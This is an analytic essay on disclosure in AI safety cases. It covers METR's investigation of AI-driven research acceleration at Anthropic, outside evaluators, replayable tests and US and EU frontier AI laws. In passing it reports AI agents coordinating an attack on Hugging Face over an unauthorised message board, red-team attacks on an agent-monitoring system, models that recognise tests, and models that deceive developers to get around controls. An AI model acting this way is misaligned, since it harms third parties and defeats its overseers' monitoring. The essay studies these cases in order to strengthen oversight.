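Very little has to stay entirely inside the company. Passwords, customers' data and the names of junior staff can, because they don't affect whether the argument is sound. If an item affects a claim, somebody outside should see it, even if the public can't. Belfield adds that sharing takes little work compared with training a frontier model, because the company already holds most of this information.

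### Models that the company uses itself

A company can use a powerful model for months before customers get it, or never release it. Charnock and colleagues focus on models that do privileged work inside the company, such as AI research, writing training data, testing other models, or maintaining the systems that run them. The researchers include models that are also sold to customers, because a misaligned model with this access could corrupt safety research or the training of its successor whether or not the public can use it.

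They propose disclosures under four headings:

- **Capabilities.** How the internal models relate to public ones, how they score on tests relevant to AI research, and what share of the company's internal computing they use.
- **Usage.** What tasks they do, how long they work without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
- **Safeguards.** What protections exist, whether anyone has tried to make a model fool its monitors, and how the models score on tests of misalignment.
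- **Governance.** Which uses the company forbids, who has access, and what it will do if a model behaves in a worrying way.

Companies could publish most of this in summary. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies report test scores with each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. A company could tell regulators immediately that a new model belongs to a certain family and tell the public a little later, so that competitors don't learn about it well before release. It could publish a rough measure of how its use of computing power is changing and give the exact figures to a regulator or to outsiders who have signed a confidentiality agreement.

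They would also share some of the detail about autonomy only with trusted outsiders. That seems too cautious for the basic figures. A competitor would learn little about how to build a better model from knowing whether agents typically run for minutes or days, or what share of training changes a human reviews. If one company reviewed 95% of those changes and another reviewed 20%, both could truthfully say that "human experts oversee our training process", and readers would need the figures to see how different the two companies are.

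Charnock and colleagues admit that no form of disclosure can fully protect a company from looking bad if its practices are bad. But they argue that a developer benefits from finding worrying uses, because it can deal with them before they cause a serious incident. In the earlier formula, this is true only if *V* is larger than *D*. A company is most tempted to keep quiet about problems with its internal models, because no customer will have noticed them.

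## Can outside evaluators make up for what stays unpublished?

An outside evaluator can examine the parts of a safety case that the public never sees, then publish a conclusion about them. Readers get an answer they couldn't have reached themselves, but they have to trust the evaluator. The most detailed example so far is METR's investigation of how much AI speeds up AI research at Anthropic, which METR published on 5 November 2026.

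AI systems that greatly speed up the development of their successors could produce dangerous capabilities before suitable safeguards exist. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for this speedup, which Ajeya Cotra of METR calls "dramatic acceleration". Almost all the evidence is inside the company, and much of it concerns unreleased models.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the investigation from 12 August to 29 October. They wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and whether a shortage of computing power, data or ideas was about to slow progress.

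Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for internal models, training and computing figures, counts of the code written across the company and in some research teams, internal surveys, and documents on research that AI had done by itself. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes the report at length. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic declined to hand over data in a few cases. Two Anthropic researchers met METR's team often, collected data for it and did some of the analysis. METR probably couldn't have understood the data without them, but it relied on Anthropic's staff to interpret Anthropic's records.

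The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score that Kaplan compared with perplexity. METR found that since October 2025 the index had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR describes this as roughly two years of historical progress in one year.

Nobody could have got this result from Anthropic's public releases alone. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's data included three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between July and October. Mowshowitz writes that with only the public models, one could still argue that there was a single jump when Anthropic built Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The internal models make that explanation much harder to defend.

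METR's overall judgement is less precise than the benchmark result. It thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The statistical interval can't account for the possibility that the index measures the wrong thing. The index concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and models may be improving more slowly at other work.

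The earlier period may also be a poor baseline. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report's opening, includes METR's warning that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a normal year would have brought 12 points rather than 10, a rise of 19 would be an acceleration by a factor of about 1.6. METR also says its estimate could be too low, because some growth rates have recently gone up again and the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

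### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

Anthropic's own staff gave by far the highest figures. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because faster individuals don't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

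Some invented numbers illustrate the second reason. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which researchers spend 50 writing code and analysing results and 50 waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the first part 12 times as fast, the project takes 50/12 + 50, or about 54 days. The project finishes only about 1.8 times as fast, even though the researchers are 12 times as productive at their own work.

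People also change what they do when a tool makes some tasks easier. METR, in research listed on its website, separates gains on old tasks, gains on new tasks, and gains in the value of the work, and finds that they can differ substantially. A researcher who now makes forty charts instead of four may be ten times as productive at charts, but the extra thirty-six may add little to the research.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI. Anthropic's staff mostly use the models as assistants, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

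The 80% applies to the increase in speed, so it doesn't mean that AI does 80% of the research. If the earlier rate was 1 and the current rate is 1.9, the increase is 0.9. AI's share of that is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and other causes account for the remaining 0.18. AI alone would therefore have raised the rate to

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7 times the earlier rate.

A company might instead ask how much faster it works than it would without AI. Without AI's contribution of 0.72, the rate would be 1.18 rather than 1.9, so AI makes research about 1.6 times as fast. This somewhat understates the effect, because researchers already had some help from AI during the earlier period. If that help had made them 10% faster, the figure would be about 1.7.

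Each way of counting gives a range when it is applied to METR's interval, still assuming that AI's share is exactly 80%:

| What is being compared | Low end | Best estimate | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current rate with the earlier rate | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Earlier rate plus AI's share of the increase, with the earlier rate | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Current rate with the rate if AI's share were missing | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

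The true uncertainty is larger, since the 80% is a rough estimate. In its summary, METR says only that AI probably accounts for a majority of the acceleration. If AI's share were just over half, the figure in the middle of the table would be about 1.5.

### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

Anthropic published several figures of its own in the months before METR's report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said in its August risk report that AI had made internal research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. This comparison of speed with and without AI is the one in the last row of the table. Mowshowitz reports that the September system card for Opus 5.5 gave a speedup of at least 1.5, and that the card for Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7.

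| Source | Acceleration | Models included |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 | Those available by September |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 | Without the newest internal models |
| METR's report | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) | With the newest internal models |

METR explained that its figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it had data from newer, unreleased models. All three figures are compatible with METR's interval, so the rise from one to the next is weak evidence that the pace changed between September and November. The 1.7 in the Haiku card is the total acceleration measured with fewer models, so it is a different quantity from the 1.7 calculated above, which is the part of METR's 1.9 that AI accounts for.

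After reading METR's report and Anthropic's policy, Cotra said it looked as though the "dramatic acceleration" threshold had already been crossed. She gave this as her own reading, and METR's summary of its conclusions does not include it.

Whether she is right depends on what Anthropic counts. If the threshold were a doubling and all acceleration counted, METR's overall judgement of "around twice" would put the company at or near it. If only AI's contribution counted, the best estimates of 1.6 and 1.7 would fall short, although the upper ends of both ranges would exceed it. The phrase "dramatic acceleration" doesn't make clear which figure to use. A threshold for AI-driven acceleration should name the measure, the baseline period, and how sure the company has to be, because with estimates this uncertain, those choices determine whether the threshold has been met.

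Who bears the burden of proof may matter most. If Anthropic treats the threshold as crossed only when the evidence shows that it has been, the company can carry on with an interval of 1.4 to 2.4. If Anthropic has to show that it is still below the threshold, it can't carry on with the same interval. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, so it would use the second rule.

METR also reviewed both the public and private versions of the August risk report. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Newer models therefore explain only part of the difference between Anthropic's position in August and METR's in November.

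Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against the Responsible Scaling Policy. That analysis would be useful only if it stated which of the measures in the table the company applies.

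### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its general conclusions about risk freely, and could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material.

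METR used those rights fully. It published a table of the important evidence, showing what it could and could not discuss, and said it had described every redaction relevant to its conclusions. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. Readers can therefore see roughly where the gaps are, which they usually can't do with a system card.

Outside evaluators still can't fill those gaps. METR said the report did not achieve evidence transparency, the standard Cotra had argued for, and that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement much more than was ideal. Much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it, so another competent team might have reached a different conclusion. The missing evidence would matter less if it had been clear, because a second reader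 would probably have agreed with METR.

The redactions also affect some findings more than others. The public report gives the index's growth rate and shows the internal models as points on a chart, so readers can see the trend. But Anthropic removed the details of what is driving the speedup and the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers have the least information about how much of the acceleration is due to AI and whether it will continue. They would need to know AI's share if the threshold concerns acceleration caused by AI.

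METR's finding on bottlenecks deserves particular caution. METR saw no evidence of a limit that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But it changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in its current assessment. An outsider can't tell whether more information would have changed its view again.

McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that "we redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, though the company was still weighing the arguments.

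The roadmap argument is serious, because an explanation of which research tasks AI speeds up most, and how, would be useful to every competitor. The argument is much weaker as a reason to hide evidence from a government or a second evaluator, neither of which is trying to build a better model. Mowshowitz backs a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks lawmakers should want to see the full report.

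Anthropic also had a commercial interest in what the public learned, since it was preparing to sell shares on the stock market later that month. That doesn't show that it used the redactions to protect its image. It let METR publish a finding that Anthropic's own risk report had understated the acceleration, which a company mainly worried about embarrassment would have tried to prevent.

### Six evaluators inside the company

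On 15 October, while this investigation was still under way, Anthropic announced a separate arrangement that gave METR stronger rights. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They still could not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encouraged its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment.

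Anthropic can't veto what the six publish about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions, but only in narrowly defined categories. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture. METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

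METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is setting up three tiers:

| | Acceleration investigation | First tier | Second tier | Third tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Enough for one narrow question | More information | Similar to an employee's |
| Approval to publish | Not needed for general conclusions | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
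| What Anthropic can remove | Anything not public | It can withhold approval altogether | Some information, though the evaluator can object publicly | Set categories, though the evaluator can object publicly |
| Evaluator | METR | SecureBio and others | None named | METR |

An invented example shows the difference between the first and last columns. Suppose the full report said that AI had cut the time to design a training experiment from ten days to two. In the acceleration investigation, Anthropic could delete that figure simply because it wasn't public. Under the third tier, Anthropic would have to argue that the figure fell within one of the set categories, and METR could tell readers if it found the argument weak. How much the new terms improve on the old ones will depend on how broadly Anthropic reads categories such as "architecture".

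SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier. It published a trial review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now examining the parts of the August one that cover chemical and biological weapons. NDTV reports that Anthropic may give SecureBio more access and freer publication rights once that is done. Expert review is particularly valuable here because the public can't safely see the dangerous answers, and because the CB-1 and CB-2 decisions rest more on judgement than on scores.

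Tighter control over publication may be reasonable for reviews that cover biological weapons, but a company that must approve each review before publication can also choose which ones readers see. Suppose ten reviews take place and six are favourable. If the company approves those six and two of the other four, 75% of the published reviews are favourable, compared with 60% of all the reviews. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has blocked a review. It could remove that suspicion by listing the subject and date of every review it commissions, whether or not it allows publication.

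### How much can six people check?

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place permanent examiners in the largest banks, but Krell points out that those examiners come in teams, rotate, and follow procedures developed over decades. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Other security specialists quoted in the article were more enthusiastic, and one called it the best news he had seen all week.

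Small teams can find problems. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research also found several in only three weeks. These results show that outsiders notice things company staff miss. They also suggest there were many problems to find, which partly supports Krell's view that a small team will leave some undiscovered.

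An evaluator could estimate how many vulnerabilities it missed by having two people search separately. Suppose the first finds 10 and the second finds 8, of which 4 are the same. The second person found 4 of the first person's 10, or 40%. If she found 40% of all the vulnerabilities, there are about 8/0.4 = 20 in total. Together the two have found 14, so about 6 remain. Biologists estimate animal populations this way. The method usually gives too low a total for vulnerabilities, because both searchers tend to find the easy ones, but readers would learn more from "at least 6 probably remain" than from a list of what the team found.

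More staff would also increase the company's risk, because each person with employee-level access gives attackers another possible way in. An evaluator that wants to see a company's secrets therefore has to protect them about as well as the company does. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public-facing systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

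### Who chooses the evaluator?

Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic's criteria require evaluators to be competent and independent. For example, they can't own shares in the developer or receive funding from it. METR is funded by donations and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It accepts no payment for risk assessments, though companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access to models and free tokens (units of model use), according to METR's *Featured Research* page.

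METR depends on Anthropic for access, though not for income. Anthropic gave METR unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for example. If Anthropic withdrew that access, METR would lose much of what makes its work on the company valuable. An evaluator in this position might soften a finding without being asked.

METR's record gives some reassurance. In May, METR (2026) openly criticised Anthropic's February risk report, saying its section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with too few respondents and badly framed questions. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before it could do all of it.

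That last criticism turned out to be important, because by November METR had found a large acceleration at a company where humans still directed the research. An evaluator that only wanted to keep its access would have had little reason to raise it in May, or to publish in November that the August report had understated the problem.

The May review also shows a limit of this kind of work. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it covered only one section of the report and only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, not the stronger Mythos Preview. A reader who heard that an outside organisation had reviewed the report could easily assume that METR had checked all of it.

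Readers may also worry about bias in the other direction, since people who study catastrophic risk for a living may be inclined to find it. But METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, Mowshowitz notes, and Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Their finding is more believable because it went against their expectations. The team still disagreed internally, though, and "about twice" is the view of most of those who worked on the project.

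Even an honest evaluator can't correct for the way a company chose it. Anthropic and OpenAI both pick who reviews them, and could favour organisations whose methods suit them or whose questions they find comfortable. In the week of the October announcement, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, although Anthropic had become more open as the talks went on. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about limits on access. These measures would help with any evaluator, but a company that accepts scrutiny voluntarily can later withdraw, which legally required audits would prevent.

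### What METR left out of its Hugging Face report

Outside evaluators also decide how much readers can check. In August 2026 METR published its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board. METR says the investigators were two of its own staff and a Redwood Research employee working on its behalf. As Cotra noted, the report's methods appendix left out the investigators' prompts and code.

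A description of the method lets readers look for mistakes in its design, such as a sample that covers only the agents that were easiest to study. Readers also need the prompts, because their wording can change the results. Suppose an investigator has a model sort 1,000 messages by whether the agent knew it was breaking the rules. The model might select 450 messages if the prompt's criterion is that the agent "showed any sign" of knowing, but only 150 if the criterion is that the agent "clearly stated" that it knew. A report could describe either set as messages from agents that knew, and nobody could explain the difference in counts without reading the prompts.

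With the prompts and code, other researchers could try the method on different records and see how often it makes mistakes. To repeat the original analysis, they would also need the agents' messages, which may contain details of a real attack or of a company's systems. Prompts and code usually contain fewer secrets, so evaluators have less reason to withhold them. An evaluator that asks companies for evidence transparency should publish its own tools whenever it can, and explain any omission as it would want a company to explain a redaction.

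### Tests that outsiders can replay

People who can repeat a test don't need to trust whoever ran it first. In August 2026 Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, proposed safety tests that outsiders can replay, under the title *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*. Replaying a test requires the developer to publish the test questions, scoring rules and settings, and to give outsiders access to the same version of the model.

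Suppose a developer reports that its chatbot refused 94 of 100 harmful requests. A university group sends the same requests and counts 88 refusals. Because chatbots answer partly at random, some difference is normal. The standard error of the difference between the two results is

√(0.94 × 0.06/100 + 0.88 × 0.12/100) ≈ 0.04.

A gap of 6 percentage points is therefore about 1.5 standard errors, which could easily be chance. With 1,000 requests each and the same percentages, the standard error would be about 1.3 points, and the gap would be strong evidence that something had changed. For example, the developer might have tested another version, used stricter scoring, or altered the model since. A test that outsiders can replay should come with a rule, agreed in advance, for how large a difference counts as a failure to reproduce the result.

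Many groups can replay a test without needing Anthropic or anyone else to select them, so the method avoids some of the problems with embedded evaluators. It also works well for tracking a product over time. If a company weakened a safeguard in an update, a group that reran the same requests every week might notice within days.

But a successful replay only confirms the measurement. It can't show that the requests resemble those of real attackers, that 94% is good enough, or that the company published all the tests it ran. A model that recognises the test will recognise it again in the replay, so everyone who runs it will get the same misleading result. Publishing the questions makes this worse over time, because later models may be trained on them.

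Some tests are also too dangerous to publish, including those that measure whether a model can help with biological weapons. For these, a developer could publish a cryptographic hash before testing, which is a short code calculated from the set of questions. Changing even one question would produce a different code, so an evaluator who later saw the questions in private could confirm that the developer hadn't swapped them after seeing the results. The public would still depend on the evaluator to judge whether the questions were good.

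Replays would have helped least with METR's investigation of Anthropic. Outsiders can't run Model 4, and they couldn't repeat a year of the company's research without AI to see how much slower it would have been. They could recalculate the 1.9 if Anthropic published the benchmark scores behind its index. But to check the 80%, they would need the evidence on what is driving the speedup, which Anthropic was least willing to release.

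## What must companies disclose by law, and what if a safety claim is misleading?

The main frontier AI laws in Europe and the United States make developers publish a safety framework and some test results. None of them requires a public safety case, and regulators receive much of the detail in confidence. A developer that makes a misleading safety claim can also face legal action under older laws that protect customers and investors.

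### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so most large developers follow a Code of Practice that independent experts wrote for the European Commission in 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

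The Code's safety and security chapter comes closer to requiring a safety case than any of the American laws. When a company that has signed the Code puts a model on the market, it must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must justify the claim that the remaining risk is acceptable, explain the safety margin, and describe the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The company's framework must also define measurable risk tiers. An official should therefore be able to trace a test score to a tier, and that tier to the claim that the risk is acceptable.

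The public gets much less. The company publishes summaries of its framework and Model Reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken the company's safeguards. The summaries must describe the test results and safeguards in general terms, but they need not include the justification or the conditions under which it would no longer hold. Outsiders most need these two parts, and publishing them would seldom help an attacker.

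Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving misleading answers to its requests. These powers are only a few months old, so there is little evidence of how the AI Office will treat a weak justification.

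### California

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, all of which can go in a system card.

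The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. This definition therefore excludes many ordinary harms from chatbots.

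Companies don't have to publish reports on models that they use only internally. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose, but the public has no right to see it. OpenAI therefore didn't have to publish a report on GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release it cancelled. Anthropic didn't have to publish one on the unreleased models that METR studied either, at least while they remained internal.

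Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the same office within 15 days, but the definition is narrow. Three of its four categories require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The July attack on Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, so it would probably be reportable only under the fourth. That category applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, does so outside a test designed to provoke this, and does so in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute each of those conditions. The public will see only anonymous totals, in annual reports starting in 2027.

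Developers can redact trade secrets and anything whose disclosure would endanger public safety, national security or their own cybersecurity. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the original for five years. They don't have to say which safety claim the redacted information supports.

SB 53 does not require a developer to show that the numbers it publishes support a claim that the model is safe enough. The developer's framework must explain how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but those thresholds can be in words instead of numbers, and the developer does not have to justify the remaining risk. It could report a 94% refusal rate and say that it considered the result, without saying what score would have stopped the release.

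Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. One required annual outside audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Later changes listed by the California Legislature cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and took internal-use assessments out of public view.

California added two laws in 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, which began as bills about outside checks on AI. As first proposed, SB 813 would have let private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits, while AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors. Readers can use a register to find out who examined a model, but they would still need the developer's claims to know what the examination covered.

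### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that the act covers models and developers of the same size as California's law. The main duties, redaction rules and ban on misleading statements are nearly the same.

Where New York's law differs from California's, it favours the regulator. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework to describe the company's methods "in detail", a phrase missing from the California law. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and the state has to agree to any change in the three-month schedule for internal-use reports. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that a new office in the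 Department of Financial Services can also make rules. That power could matter more than the wording of the Act, because an office that reads many reports can learn which details companies tend to leave out.

Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026 and added an annual independent audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the audits and the duty to publish a framework start in January 2028. It argues that the three states have together created a national standard in practice, since developers release the same models across the country.

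The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the Senate's version of the bill, would bar the auditor from having a financial interest in the developer or receiving pay that depends on the result. The auditor would see unredacted documents, though the developer could make it read them on site and forbid it to take notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials would also receive the redacted copy, so the auditor may be the only outsider who sees everything.

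These terms would remove some of the weaknesses of voluntary access, since a developer couldn't cancel the audit or block publication of unfavourable results. But the developer would still choose the auditor, and the auditor checks compliance. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit as covering the Act's obligations and the company's internal controls. If a framework allows a model to help with one cyberattack in ten, a company that follows it could pass the audit.

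The Senate's version also requires summaries of test results in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". This would make it easy to put hundreds of results from different companies side by side, but the numbers might mean different things, because the Senate's version doesn't require companies to give a claim, a threshold or a sample size with each result.

| | The public sees | Only the regulator sees | Must the developer argue that the risk is acceptable? | Maximum fine |
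|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Summaries of the framework and Model Reports, where necessary | Full framework and Model Reports, serious incidents | Yes, to the AI Office, if it signed the Code | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California | Framework, summaries of risk assessments and results | Internal-use summaries, incident reports | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from 2027 | The same, with a more detailed framework | The same | No | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
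| Illinois, fully from 2028 | The same as California, plus an audit summary and redacted audit | Internal-use summaries, incident reports | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) is the source for the Illinois fines. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

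### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump on what he calls super intelligence. The accord is not enforceable in court. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company.

A voluntary promise can have legal consequences once a company advertises it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer law, has brought cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part in a voluntary privacy scheme. The FTC could use the same reasoning against an AI company that falsely told customers an independent auditor checks its models.

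### How a safety statement becomes a legal claim

The outcome of a lawsuit over a safety statement usually depends on how the audience would understand the statement and what evidence the company had for it. Several US laws could apply to the same statement.

| Law | Who can sue | What makes a statement unlawful | Must they show intent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection | The FTC, state attorneys general and, in many states, customers | It is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to their choice | Usually not |
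| Liability for a share prospectus | Investors who bought the shares | It is untrue or misleadingly incomplete about something that matters to investors | Not against the company |
| Securities fraud | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and investors | The same, in connection with buying or selling shares | Yes, or recklessness |
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | It is materially false or misleading about catastrophic risk, or about following the framework | No, but there is an exception for good faith |

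Consumer law comes closest to requiring traceability. The FTC expects companies to have a reasonable basis for any factual claim they state or imply in advertising before they make it. In April 2025, for example, it accused Workado of advertising 98% accuracy for its AI-text detector. Independent testing had found only 53% accuracy on general text. The FTC said the company had built the tool for academic writing, and a figure that is roughly right for one kind of text can still mislead people about the product.

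Suppose the developer in the invented chatbot example advertised "99.93% of harmful requests blocked". If parents would reasonably take this to mean that their children are very unlikely to get a harmful answer, the developer would need evidence for that, and the 3,000 attempts by its paid testers would not be enough. But if the figure appeared only in a technical report, a state might struggle to show that it influenced any customer.

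SB 53's ban on misleading statements applies wherever a frontier developer makes them, and the state doesn't have to find a customer who relied on them. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable. A developer that sincerely believed its 2 failures in 3,000 proved a rate below 0.1%, without calculating the uncertainty, might not meet the reasonableness condition. But the ban covers only statements about catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework, so a challenge to a claim that a chatbot is safe for teenagers would normally have to rely on consumer law.

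Lying to a regulator is a separate offence, as Cruise found when it paid a criminal fine over a false report.

### Eight states against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that they accuse OpenAI of breaking consumer-protection laws by presenting ChatGPT as safe and suitable for young people without adequately disclosing the risks. Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*, drawing on the Associated Press, reports that the states also accuse the company of misleading users about whether it had tested the product adequately. The states say the chatbot has given dangerous medical advice and encouraged suicide and violence.

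No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said no system can be perfect and pointed to parental controls, break reminders and age-based protections, according to The Tribune's *Eight US states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT safety*. Some of the incidents may date from before August, when OpenAI introduced a teen version with stronger protections. The states reply that adding safeguards doesn't show the chatbot is now safe enough.

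To win on the claim about testing, a state would probably have to show what OpenAI told people, how they would have understood it, and how the tests fell short of that understanding. Each side can demand documents from the other before a trial, so the suits could bring out evidence that no law requires companies to disclose. But judges can keep such documents secret, and many cases settle before the public learns much.

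The states want fines and changes to ChatGPT. TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* reports that Arkansas also wants to restrict the development of self-improving models until OpenAI adds more safeguards. The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* describes the demand as a ban that would apply unless OpenAI can show that such models are aligned with human values. If a court agreed, OpenAI would carry the burden of proof, as the writer of a safety case does. A consumer-protection suit is an odd way to impose that burden, and a judge would have to decide what counts as showing that a model is aligned, which researchers haven't settled.

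Florida had already sued OpenAI in June. On 30 September, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The investigation is not a finding that any of them misled the public. The FTC can demand internal documents, so it could compare the companies' statements about safety with their own test results.

### Did OpenAI follow its framework for GPT-5.3-Codex?

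The first public dispute over compliance with SB 53 began in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* treated the model as High in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards", although OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level.

According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the safeguards the framework requires include protections against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, said OpenAI did not appear to have put these protections in place before the release.

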